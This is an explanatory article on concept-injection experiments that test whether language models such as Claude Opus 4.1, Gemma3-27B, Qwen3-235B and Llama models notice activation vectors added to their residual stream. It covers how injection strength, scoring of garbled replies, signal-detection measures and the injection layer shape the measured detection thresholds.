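# Injection-strength thresholds in language models' detection of implanted concepts

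## What does it mean to inject a concept and ask a model whether it noticed?

Concept injection tests whether a large language model can report on its own internal states. Researchers take a pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept, such as dust or poetry, add it to the model's computation while the model reads an unrelated text, and ask whether the model detects anything unusual. The text is the same with or without the added pattern, so the model cannot find the answer there. Lindsey (2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, reported and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings. Since the first version of the study appeared in October 2025, several groups have run similar experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters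 anyone can download.

The outcome depends heavily on how strongly the researchers add the pattern. The model mostly fails to report weak injections, reports some intermediate ones, and produces incoherent output when the injection is strong. Some readers apply the philosopher Timothy Williamson's margin-for-error principle here, which limits what one can know close to a boundary. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the researchers added, what they asked and how they counted the answers.

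### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at each token position accumulates the outputs of all the layers so far. This running vector is called the residual stream, and the numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers, and its residual stream holds 5,376 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

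Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, draw the residual stream as a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer. If a researcher changes the numbers in one cell, the change carries through the later layers of the same column. It can also spread to the columns of later tokens through attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. Earlier tokens and earlier layers stay the same. The researcher can therefore alter a few chosen cells and let the model compute everything downstream as usual.

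### Building a concept vector

To get a vector for "dust", Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about dust." and records the activations of one layer at the last token before the reply. Lindsey repeats this with 100 baseline words, such as desks, gondolas and laughter, averages the results and subtracts the average from the activations for dust. The subtraction cancels most of what the requests have in common, such as their format and the fact that a reply is due. The remainder is a concept vector, a direction in activation space that separates dust from an arbitrary word. Lindsey makes 50 of these vectors from a random list of words that also includes satellites, trumpets and secrecy.

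Lindsey concedes that a vector made this way may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one. Still, such vectors seem to capture something of their concepts, because adding them strongly enough during ordinary conversation pulls the output towards the concept, an effect researchers call steering. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) extract their vectors differently, using principal component analysis on pairs of contrasting prompts. They checked that the vector for "cat" made their model talk about cats without any prompting.

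The injection itself is one addition, which Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, write as

h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream at a given token position in the chosen layer, v is the concept vector from that same layer, and α is the injection strength. At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 2 the running vector moves by twice the difference between "dust" and the average word. The layers above then process the altered vector like any other.

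### One trial

Lindsey's trial opens with a message from someone who claims to be an interpretability researcher with access to the model's internals. The writer says they can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's "mind", and will do so on half of the trials. The transcript then includes a prewritten "Ok." as the model's reply. Next, the writer announces the first trial and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about.

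Lindsey adds the vector from the blank line just before the words "Trial 1" and keeps adding it at every later token, including those the model produces. The model therefore processes the explanation of the experiment without the vector, but processes the question and produces its answer with the vector added. On a control trial the model receives the same text and no vector. Models choose their words with some randomness, so a single reply is weak evidence. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, with α set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. In 100 control trials, the production versions of Claude never claimed to detect a thought.

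The model replies in free text, which must then be classified. Lindsey used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with written grading instructions; Macar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini. Such a judge can misread a reply, and some groups have done without one. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, inject a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or at none, and ask the model for the label or the word "none". They take the answer from the logits at the first output position, before the model has written anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, compare the logits of "YES" and "NO" in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. In their set-up, the "NO" logit is 3.96 higher than the "YES" logit without any injection, so they measure how much an injection changes that difference. An injection may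 therefore shift the logits considerably while the model still answers "NO".

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

A correct answer is not enough for Lindsey to speak of introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state has to meet four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
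- Internality: the causal path from state to description runs inside the model, without a detour through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has registered the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, and does not merely turn the state into words.

A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is correct, but it may be repeating something from its training, in which case the statement isn't grounded in the model's internal state. Researchers designed injection with this problem in mind. The experimenter knows whether a vector was injected and which one, and can compare the model's replies with those from control trials on the same text.

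The order of words in the reply matters because of internality. The vector stays on while the model writes, and it makes the concept word more likely whether or not the model has detected anything. Once the model has written the word, it can infer from its own output that something odd is going on, much as a human reader of the transcript could. In one of Lindsey's examples, which used the vector for "amphitheaters", the model first wrote that it detected no injected thought, then that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and then broke off to say that it did detect one. Lindsey's judge scores that reply as a failure and also rejects any reply that begins with the concept word. A "yes" that comes before the word cannot be based on having read it. Zou and colleagues meet the same requirement more strictly by scoring a single token with no earlier output before it.

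The metacognitive criterion is harder to test. If someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever makes it say "love", the model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence would be true, but the model would not have recognised anything until the sentence was complete. Lindsey instead asks whether there is an injected thought at all, because an urge to say a word such as "dust" would not by itself make the model answer "yes". This evidence is indirect, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown a metacognitive representation.

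Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that accurate reports could settle whether a model introspects. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an internal vector exceeds some limit. The rule would detect many injections, but nothing in it would represent the system's state as a state. Zou and colleagues require less. They read Lindsey's criteria as counting the detection of an internally caused change as introspective access, provided the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer. The disagreement is partly about the word "introspection", and it matters less for the study of thresholds, since even the imaginary rule has a measurable threshold.

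### Counting the answers

Macar and colleagues report several measures instead of a single success rate. The detection rate is the share of injection trials on which the model says it notices an injection, and the false-positive rate is the share of control trials on which it says so. Identification means naming the right concept, and the introspection rate is the share of injection trials with both detection and identification. In Gemma3-27B, with injections at layer 37 and α = 2, the detection rate was 10.8% and the introspection rate was 4.6%. The model therefore failed to name the right concept in more than half of the injection trials on which it reported an injection.

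Lindsey's figure of about 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 is an introspection rate. If the injected concept was dust and the model says yes but names mirrors, the reply counts as a failure, even though the model appears to have detected something. The model's detection rate under the same conditions must therefore be at least as high as the introspection rate, and may be much higher. Reading the remaining 80% as denials overestimates how often the model misses an injection.

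There is also reason to expect a model's success at detection to differ from its success at identification. If a researcher adds a "bread" vector in a late layer, it would not be surprising for the model to produce the word "bread", but to answer the yes-or-no question, the model has to use some information about whether its activations fit the context. Macar and colleagues test naming separately by writing the beginning of the reply themselves, up to "The thought is about", and letting the model finish the sentence. They call the share of correct completions the forced identification rate.

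Even a simple detection rate can depend on how incoherent replies are counted. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) exclude garbled, off-topic and hallucinated replies as uninformative. Macar and colleagues instruct their judge to mark incoherent replies as "no". If 100 strong injections produce 70 garbled replies, 15 coherent claims of detection and 15 denials, the detection rate is 50% (15 of 30) by the first method and 15% (15 of 100) by the second. Near the strength at which replies become incoherent, the two methods can produce detection curves with quite different shapes from the same replies.

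### Sensitivity and criterion

A model can fail to report an injection because the injection left little trace, or because the model rarely says yes. Signal-detection theory, a standard tool in research on human perception, separates these two causes. It assumes that the amount of evidence varies from trial to trial and that the observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a fixed level. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, draws explicitly on this tradition in using control trials, which psychologists call catch trials.

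Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence on injection trials and on control trials, in units of the trial-to-trial noise. The criterion, c, is the level of evidence required for a yes, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas, which assume that the noise is normally distributed and equally large on both kinds of trial:

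d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here, the hit rate is the detection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2.

Suppose one model reports 50% of injections and gives false positives on 2.3% of control trials. Its d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2, and its c is 1, which means it leans toward answering no. Another model reports 84% of injections and gives false positives on 16% of control trials. Its d′ is also 2, from 1 − (−1), but its c is 0. The second model reports more injections only because it answers yes more readily. Dong and colleagues found a real case of this in a different task, where models had to decide whether a request needed a tool. Two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called the tool and the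 other called it on most examples.

Many injection experiments record no false positives, and because z(0%) is minus infinity, the formula then gives no finite d′. A record of no false positives is also consistent with quite different values of d′. A model with a true false-positive rate of 3% would still get through 100 control trials without an error about one time in twenty. If it detected half of the injections, its d′ would be 1.9. With the same detection rate and a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, its d′ would be 3.1.

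The criterion is the amount of evidence inside the model that is enough for it to say yes, whereas the detection threshold is the injection strength at which the detection rate is halfway between the false-positive rate and the highest detection rate. A model may have a low detection threshold because even weak injections leave clear evidence, or because little evidence is enough for it to say yes.

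### Why "strength 4" differs between studies

Papers measure injection strength, α, on different scales. Macar and colleagues multiply the concept vector by α without rescaling it after the subtraction. Hahami and colleagues first rescale it to length 1, where "length" (or norm) is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rubin and colleagues also start from a vector of length 1, but multiply it by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so that α = 1 adds a vector about as long as the one already there. Zou and colleagues do much the same, but use the length of the particular activation they alter.

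To illustrate the effect, suppose the residual stream has length 50, the unscaled concept vector has length 10, and α = 4 throughout.

| What α multiplies | Study | Length of the added vector | Relative to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled concept vector | Macar and colleagues | 40 | 80% |
| Vector of length 1 | Hahami and colleagues | 4 | 8% |
| Vector of length 1, times the typical residual length | Rubin and colleagues | 200 | 400% |

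At the same "strength 4", the push in the top row is ten times as large as in the middle row, and the push in the bottom row is fifty times as large as in the middle row. The differences can be larger in practice. The unscaled vectors in Gemma3-27B have an average length of 4,664 at layer 37, so α = 4 adds a vector of length about 18,656. Singh and colleagues use two scales within one paper. They scale the vectors for Llama and Qwen models to length 1 but leave those for Gemma unscaled because Gemma's activations are so large.

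Unscaled vectors also differ in length. In Gemma3-27B, the standard deviation of their lengths is 982, and at the same α, a vector one standard deviation longer than average produces an injection about 50% larger than a vector one standard deviation shorter than average. This could explain part of any difference in threshold between concepts. Studies also differ in how many tokens they inject into, from a single token in Zou and colleagues' task to the entire question and reply in Lindsey's.

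Converting all injection strengths to relative lengths would make them only partly comparable. Rubin and colleagues caution that vectors of equal relative length may not disrupt the model's computation equally. Direction also matters. When Zou and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, the models located the injection less often than they would have by guessing. Strengths are therefore best compared within one study, for one model and one layer.

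## How do the model's reports change as the injection gets stronger?

Lindsey tried four injection strengths on Claude Opus 4.1. Strengths 2 and 4 produced the most correct reports, in roughly equal numbers. The introspection rate of about 20% comes from this range, at the best layer. The model typically denied detecting a concept when the injection was weaker. Stronger injections made the concept dominate the reply, often leaving only garbled text.

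### From denial to garbled text

Opus 4.1's replies changed as the "dust" vector got stronger. At strength 2, the model wrote that a sense of dust felt "artificially prominent", concluded that it did detect an injected thought, and named dust. At a higher strength it wrote, "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", which describes a speck in its surroundings and doesn't answer whether it detected an injected thought. Its replies for "poetry" changed similarly. At strength 2 it hesitantly reported a thought about "language itself, or perhaps poetry", and at a higher strength it began, "I find poetry as a living breath". A strong injection of "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which Lindsey counts as a loss of the model's sense of identity. He calls such effects "brain damage" (his quotation marks).

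The vector's effect on the model's wording grows more steadily with strength than the rate of correct reports does. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength rose. Its answers were still coherent at strength 2 and became incoherent only at higher strengths.

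The vector may affect the model's reply even when the model denies detecting it. When Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed", although nothing in the prompt concerned the sea. Lindsey scores the reply as a failure, but allows that the model may have detected something and that another tendency, such as an impulse to refuse, masked it.

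Similar denials occur in Gemma3-27B, the main model in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. At strength 4, the model never reported an injection of "irony", "mirrors" or "silk" in 100 trials per concept. One "irony" reply denied any injected thought and then compared the model to "a character in a philosophical joke". A "mirrors" reply denied the injection and then discussed the limits of self-perception. The "silk" example was a plain denial with no trace of the concept.

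Lindsey suggests that the model may deny an injection at low strength because the concept is "below threshold", too weak for the model to detect. He adds that the model misses some concepts even at strengths sufficient for others, which he takes as a more genuine failure of introspection. This distinction only works if all concepts share a threshold. If thresholds vary, a concept that the model misses at strength 4 may also be below its threshold, just as an easier concept may be at strength 1.

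Intermediate strengths also work best in a task that doesn't ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, at strengths from 1 to 16. In some trials he asked the model which word it thought about while reading the sentence, and in others he asked it to repeat the sentence. At intermediate strengths, in a certain range of layers, Opus 4.1 could name the injected word and also copy the sentence exactly. The injection has to be strong enough for the model to name the word but weak enough not to disrupt the copying.

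The 20% figure represents about 10 successes in 50 trials, which is compatible with true rates from 11% to 33%. Lindsey also chose the best of many combinations of layer and strength, which tends to favour lucky results. However, a slightly different prompt gave 18% in 50 trials, so the choice probably didn't inflate the figure much. Because each strength was double the one before, the true peak could lie between tested strengths, such as at 3. Lindsey tested models from 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later Claude models may have different thresholds or coherence limits.

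### Random and negated vectors

The length of the added vector cannot explain these results by itself. When Lindsey injected vectors with random directions, Opus 4.1 noticed none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then only 9 out of 100. Concept vectors work best at a quarter or half of that length.

Nine in 100 is still more than the false-positive rate of zero, but comparing it with 20% makes the random vectors look better than they should. A random vector has no correct name, so any claim to have noticed something counts, whereas the 20% introspection rate also requires the model to name the concept correctly.

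The difference is probably due to geometry. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction that the model uses. In Gemma3-27B, with 5,376 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1.4% of its length along a given direction. Most of a random injection may therefore lie along directions that hardly affect the later layers. A concept vector comes from the model's own activations, so more of its length should lie along directions that do affect them.

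Lindsey also reversed concept vectors, subtracting αv from the residual stream instead of adding it. At strength 4, these negated vectors worked about as well as the originals. A negated "dust" vector has no obvious meaning, because it moves the activations away from dust relative to an average word, not towards some opposite of dust. When asked what it had noticed with random or negated vectors, the model gave words such as "mirror", "water", "home" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made these words up, although it may still have detected that something was there.

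The model responds about equally to a concept vector and its negation, so detection probably depends on how far the injection moves the activations, at least along some directions. Negating the vector should have ruined detection if the model needed to recognise the concept, and should have pushed the model towards "no" if each concept vector simply pushed it towards "yes" in proportion to its strength.

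### Strength sweeps in open-weight models

Researchers have found a similar progression in models not trained to detect injections. The table shows the main sweeps, but the strengths are not comparable between rows.

| Model | Study | Strengths tried | Change with strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Most correct reports at 2 and 4; later, garbled text |
| Gemma3-27B | Macar and colleagues | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Detection rate 10.8% at 2 and 38.2% at 4; highest introspection rate at 4 |
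| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 6 | Fewer coherent replies as strength rises; collapse at 6 in late layers |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 3 to 11 | Detection rate below 25% at 3 to 6; almost no coherent replies at 11 |

In Gemma3-27B, doubling the strength from 2 to 4 raised the detection rate about three and a half times, to 38.2%, while false positives stayed at 0%. The 38.2% is an average over 500 concepts with 100 trials each, so the uncertainty from sampling replies is small. Macar and colleagues found no such rise in the base version of the model, which was trained only to predict text. Its detection rate stayed between 39.5% and 41.7% at strengths up to 4, and it reported an injection on 42.3% of control trials. These results show that the base model's answers have nothing to do with the injection, even though its detection rate at strength 4 is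 slightly higher than the finished model's.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* covers two much larger models, Qwen3-235B from Alibaba and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, with 821 concepts. Llama responded only to comparatively high injection strengths (α). At strengths from 3 to 6, its detection rate stayed below 25% even in the best layer. Lederman and Mahowald therefore restricted their main analysis to strengths 7 to 10, where the detection rate was at least 25% in the best layer and at least 5% of replies were coherent in every layer. At 11, coherence collapsed almost completely.

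On this evidence, Llama's usable range is narrow. Its strongest injection is only about 1.4 times its weakest, so a sweep that doubles the strength at each step could miss most of the range. The lower end depends partly on the chosen cut-off, and using 15% instead of 25% might have admitted weaker injections. For Qwen, the lowest strength tested was 3.5, following an earlier replication by another researcher, so the sweep may not include the point at which reports begin.

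The usable range of strengths also depends on the layer, so a single coherence limit for the whole model would be misleading. In Qwen, replies stayed highly coherent at low and moderate strengths in the early and middle layers, while the collapse at strength 6 affected layers from 80 onwards.

### How scoring changes the curve

The fall in the detection rate at high strength is partly a product of scoring, since Lindsey and Macar and colleagues count incoherent replies as failures and Lederman and Mahowald leave them out. A simple equation connects the two rates:

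detection rate over all trials = share of coherent replies × detection rate among coherent replies

As the injection gets stronger, the first factor on the right, coherence, falls, while the second, detection, may keep rising. Their product rises as long as the gain in detection outweighs the loss of coherence, and falls afterwards. The invented results below, with 100 trials at each strength, show the effect on the whole curve.

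| Strength | Garbled | Claims of detection | Denials | Rate with garbled replies as failures | Rate without garbled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 5 | 19 | 76 | 19% | 20% |
| 4 | 20 | 32 | 48 | 32% | 40% |
| 8 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| 16 | 95 | 3 | 2 | 3% | 60% |

When garbled replies count as failures, the detection rate peaks at 32% at strength 4 and then drops. When they are excluded, the rate is still rising at strength 16, where it reaches 60%. Excluding them also raises the detection threshold, which is the strength at which the rate reaches half its maximum. The threshold is about 1.8 (a rate of 16%, by linear interpolation) when garbled replies count as failures, and 3 (a rate of 30%) when they are excluded.

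Counting garbled replies as failures groups them with denials, although a model that writes "dust dust dust" has not denied anything. The falling part of the detection curve can then look like a loss of detection, even if the model has only lost the ability to answer.

Excluding the garbled replies avoids this mistake but leaves a selected group. The remaining replies may come mainly from vectors that disturbed the model less, and those vectors may not be typical. There can also be very few replies left. In the invented example, the 60% at strength 16 is based on only five. Lederman and Mahowald's rule could include a setting where just 5% of replies are coherent, which is 41 of 821 trials.

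One of their follow-up experiments gives an idea of the size of the effect. They ran Qwen five times per concept with injections at layer 35 and strength 6, for a total of 4,105 trials, and report 2,915 coherent replies. If that number covers all five runs, they left out 29% of the trials. A detection rate of 50% among the coherent replies would then be about 36% of all trials. They considered this setting one of the most informative. The gap between the two rates would be wider in late layers, where coherence is worse.

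The safest practice is to report the shares of claims, denials and incoherent replies separately at every strength. This is essential for a study of misses, because only the denials are misses. In the invented example, the number of denials falls from 98 to 2 as the strength rises, but readers can't see this drop from either detection rate alone.

### The psychometric function

Psychologists describe how often an observer reports a stimulus of a given strength with a psychometric function. It usually has an S-shape, with few reports of weak stimuli, a steep rise and then a plateau. For injections, one convenient version is

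P(α) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(α), where F(α) = 1 / (1 + (θ/α)^s)

P(α) is the detection rate at strength α, and four numbers fix the curve:

- γ is the floor, which is the false-positive rate.
- 1 − λ is the ceiling, the rate that the curve approaches at high strength. It stays below 100% if the model sometimes says no however strong the injection is.
- θ is the detection threshold, since F is one half at α = θ.
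- s sets the slope. The larger it is, the smaller the range of strengths over which the model goes from rarely reporting an injection to usually reporting it.

The false-positive rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and recorded no false positives. Some numbers outside this range led the model to report injections that hadn't happened, and with "Trial 30" it reliably claimed to detect apples. Control trials also can't reveal a bias toward answering yes that arises only when a vector is present. Such a bias would raise the rate of reported detections on injected trials without raising the measured false-positive rate.

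The ceiling of the detection rate is even harder to measure, because a very strong injection makes the model's output incoherent before the rate has clearly levelled off. The function relating detection rate to injection strength therefore covers at most the strengths at which the output is still coherent. In an ordinary hearing test, by contrast, the experimenter can play a loud tone and see how often the listener still fails to report it.

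Gemma3-27B's estimated threshold and slope depend on the assumed ceiling. Its measured floor is 0%, and its detection rates are 10.8% at strength 2 and 38.2% at strength 4. The curve through these two points has a threshold of 4.9 and a slope of 2.4 if the ceiling is 100%, or a threshold of 2.9 and a slope of 3.6 if the ceiling is 50%. Both curves fit the points exactly, so whether strength 4 is above or below the threshold depends on which ceiling is correct. More measurements between strength 4 and the coherence limit would help to decide between the curves.

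Macar and colleagues found that Gemma's detection rate followed an S-shaped curve when they varied the direction of the injected vector. They divided their concepts into those that the model detected on at least 32% of trials and those that it detected less often, averaged the vectors in each group, and injected mixtures of the two averages. A weight of 0 gave the average for the less often detected group, a weight of 1 gave the average for the other group, and larger weights went further in the same direction. The detection rate rose with the weight and passed 50% at about 1.15. The result suggests that the model's reports can change over a limited range of one quantity when the rest stays fixed, although this weight is not an injection strength.

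### Why an average curve can mislead

Most published curves combine many concepts. If these have different thresholds, the average rises more gradually than the curve for any one of them. As an invented example, suppose that "garlic" has a threshold of 2 and "silk" a threshold of 6, and that both have a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 6. Suppose also that the model stays coherent throughout.

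| Strength | Garlic | Silk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 92% | 2% | 47% |
| 4 | 98% | 8% | 53% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 100% | 85% | 92% |

The detection rate for either concept alone rises from 10% to 90% when the injection strength roughly doubles, but the average rate rises that much only when the strength increases nearly fivefold. The average in the last column therefore overstates the range of strengths over which the model detects the injection of a given concept only some of the time.

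The average also has a misleading threshold. It reaches 50% at a strength of about 3.5, where the model reports garlic on 96% of trials and silk on 4%. Neither concept is near its own threshold, so an experimenter who chose this strength to study borderline cases would find almost none.

Detection rates vary widely between concepts. At strength 4 in Gemma, Macar and colleagues found that the model never reported 63 of 500 concepts in 100 trials each, and reported 55 on at least 90% of trials. The average of 38.2% describes neither group well. If every concept had a true detection rate of 38.2%, it would be practically impossible for even one to go unreported in 100 trials. But measurements at a single strength can't show whether the 63 concepts have thresholds above 4 or whether the model would still not report them at any strength up to the coherence limit.

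Few existing sweeps have enough trials to estimate a threshold for each concept. Lindsey ran 50 trials per setting with words drawn at random from a list of 50, or about one trial per concept. Lederman and Mahowald ran exactly one per concept in their main experiment. These data can show an average across concepts but not the shape of the curve for each one. The 100 trials per concept in Gemma come closer, since a measured rate of 50% then has a standard error of five percentage points. A researcher would need about that many trials at each of several closely spaced strengths to find where the reports for one concept change from mostly "no" to mostly "yes".

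## Why does the layer of injection matter?

The choice of injection layer can affect the detection rate as much as the injection strength does. When Lederman and Mahowald averaged over all the strengths they tried, Qwen3-235B's detection rate still ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer. The best layer also differed between studies. Llama 3.1 8B detected injected concepts best when the injection was close to its first layer, and Claude Opus 4.1 when it was about two thirds of the way through.

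### Layer profiles in six models

The table shows how six models' results depend on the injection layer. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, to detect injections. The other five had no such training. Percentages in brackets give each layer's depth within its model.

| Model | Study | Task | Result by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | Detect and name the concept | Best about two thirds of the way through |
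| Gemma3-27B | Macar and colleagues | Detect and name the concept | Best at layer 37 of 62 (60%) |
| Gemma3-27B | Macar and colleagues | Detect the injection | Best in the middle layers |
| Gemma3-27B | Macar and colleagues | Name the concept (forced identification) | Rises towards the late layers |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | Detect the injection | 53.9% at L30 (32%), 3.6% at L80 (85%) |
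| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | Detect and name the concept | 13.9% at L70 (74%), 1.3% at L80 (85%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | Detect the injection | 31.7% at L30 (24%), 4.3% at L70 (56%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | Detect and name the concept | 12.9% at L30 (24%), 0.7% at L80 (63%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hahami and colleagues | Find the injected sentence among ten | Up to 88% at layer 2 of 32 (6%), chance beyond layer 8 (25%) |
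| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | Rivera and Africa | Detect the injection | Reliable at 50% to 83% depth, degenerate at 25% |

Lederman and Mahowald call L20 to L90 "injection layers", so the table lists them as layer numbers, out of 94 in Qwen and 126 in Llama. If they were percentages of depth, Llama's best layer would be at 30% instead of 24%, and Qwen's would hardly change. On either reading, detection peaks in roughly the first third of both models, much earlier than in Opus and Gemma3-27B. If the labels are layer numbers, the Llama sweep stops at layer 90 and leaves out more than a quarter of the model.

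The Qwen figures need some caution. In a second experiment, under what appears to be the same condition, Lederman and Mahowald report detection rates of 19.0% to 36.6% at L20 to L80, and 3.6% at L85. Detection collapses in the late layers in both experiments, but the peak rate and the layer where the collapse begins differ. Lederman and Mahowald exclude garbled replies, so these don't explain the collapse, but a yes-bias may inflate the rates at some of the other layers.

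Lindsey measured Opus 4.1's introspection rate at each layer using injection strength 2 and 50 trials per layer, which is too few trials to distinguish layers with similar rates. In the other Claude models, the rate typically also peaked in the second half of the layers, though not always as sharply.

### Detection and naming work best at different layers

Gemma3-27B detects injections best at a different layer from the one where it names the concept best. The introspection rate, which requires both detection and naming, is highest at layer 37. Macar and colleagues also found that the concepts the model detects most often are the ones it names most reliably, but only for injections in the middle to late layers. They conclude that detection and naming involve mostly separate mechanisms, which may overlap in certain layers.

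The gap is wider in Qwen, whose detection rate peaks at L30 but which most often detects and correctly names a concept at L70. At L35, only 6.1% of its coherent replies named the right concept. This may explain why Macar and colleagues used layer 75 in Qwen. They had picked Gemma's layer by its introspection rate, and in Qwen the same rule would favour a layer near L70 over L30. A study that picks its layer this way may overestimate the model's detection threshold, because the model might notice weaker injections at a layer where it cannot name them. In Llama 3.1 405B, however, both rates peak at L30.

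Models name the injected concept better in late layers partly because the vector directly affects their choice of words. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in Qwen by removing the vector at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. Detection rates hardly changed, but from L50 onwards the model mentioned the injected concept much less often than when the vector stayed on. At L20 to L40 there was no significant difference. So at later layers, much of the apparent naming depends on the vector remaining active while the model writes. The comparison counts any appearance of the concept word because the language model that graded the replies accepted too many answers as correct.

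The timing of Qwen's guesses is harder to interpret. Lederman and Mahowald counted how many words Qwen wrote before it named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words regardless of layer, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at L20 and about 43 at L35. If later injections simply made Qwen say the word more directly, correct guesses should have come sooner at L35. But both layers are below L50, where the continuing push begins to make a clear difference, so this experiment doesn't test the late layers.

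### Finding the injected sentence

A yes-or-no question can't separate detection from a general tendency to say yes. Hahami and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 8B ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly," and told it that one of them contained an injected thought. They added a concept vector only to the tokens of that sentence. They wrote the beginning of the reply, up to the word "SENTENCE", and took the number with the highest logit as the model's answer.

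Each trial was repeated until every one of the ten sentences had received the injection once. A model that always chose sentence 3 would be right exactly 10% of the time, and a tendency to say yes would not help it. Llama did far better than chance with injections in the first few layers. At α = 5, it found the right sentence in 88% of trials at layer 2 and 76% at layer 3, and at α = 8 it found it in 65% at layer 4. At layers 11 to 20, its accuracy was at or below chance for every strength up to 20.

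In a related task, Hahami and colleagues injected two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths so that a preference for one position would cancel out. With injections at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7, where guessing would give 50%. Strengths 3 and 5 were harder to tell apart. Across layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47%, no better than guessing.

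To explain the decline, Hahami and colleagues traced the effects of an injection at layer 2 through the later layers, using five sentences instead of ten. They started with the attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. For each head, they identified the sentence that gained the most attention from the final token after the injection. In layer 3, this was the injected sentence for all 32 heads. In layers 20 to 31, it was the injected sentence 37% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance.

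The model needs more layers to turn this information into an answer. Hahami and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into logits as though it were the last layer. The answer read out this way was correct in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Meanwhile, the part of the injection's effect that lay along the injected vector shrank roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and the residual stream moved back towards the direction it would have had without an injection.

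According to this explanation, an early injection succeeds because attention can carry its trace to the final token, and later layers can work out the answer before the trace fades. An injection at layer 20 is too late because only 11 layers remain and the model appears to need 10 to 15.

Fading must explain less of the difference than the shortage of layers does. An injection at layer 2 has 29 layers in which to fade and an injection at layer 20 has only 11, so fading alone should favour the late injection. Hahami and colleagues traced the attention heads only for an injection at layer 2. Repeating the analysis at layer 20 would establish whether attention still carries the trace to the final token after a late injection.

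### Noticing an injection after saying the word

A layer receives input only from the layers below it. This holds even as the model writes more tokens, because attention in a given layer reads the earlier tokens at that same depth. If an injection leaves its first trace at layer 50, that trace can affect the layers below 50 only through the text the model writes. Each written word enters the first layer as input and passes through the whole model.

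The "amphitheaters" reply, in which Opus 4.1 noticed the injection only after writing the word, fits this pattern. Lindsey had injected the vector in a later layer, and he saw such delayed corrections especially with later layers. A plausible explanation is that the vector made the word likely but left the model too few layers to answer the question about injections. Once the word was in the text, the model could process it through all its layers and detect that it didn't belong. Lindsey did not test this explanation.

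The measured threshold also depends on whether the judge counts delayed corrections as detections. Lindsey's judge does not, and one that did would give a lower threshold from the same replies, particularly in late layers.

### What changes along with the layer

Moving an injection from one layer to another changes at least three things at once: what the vector represents, how large it is relative to the residual stream, and how many layers remain to process it.

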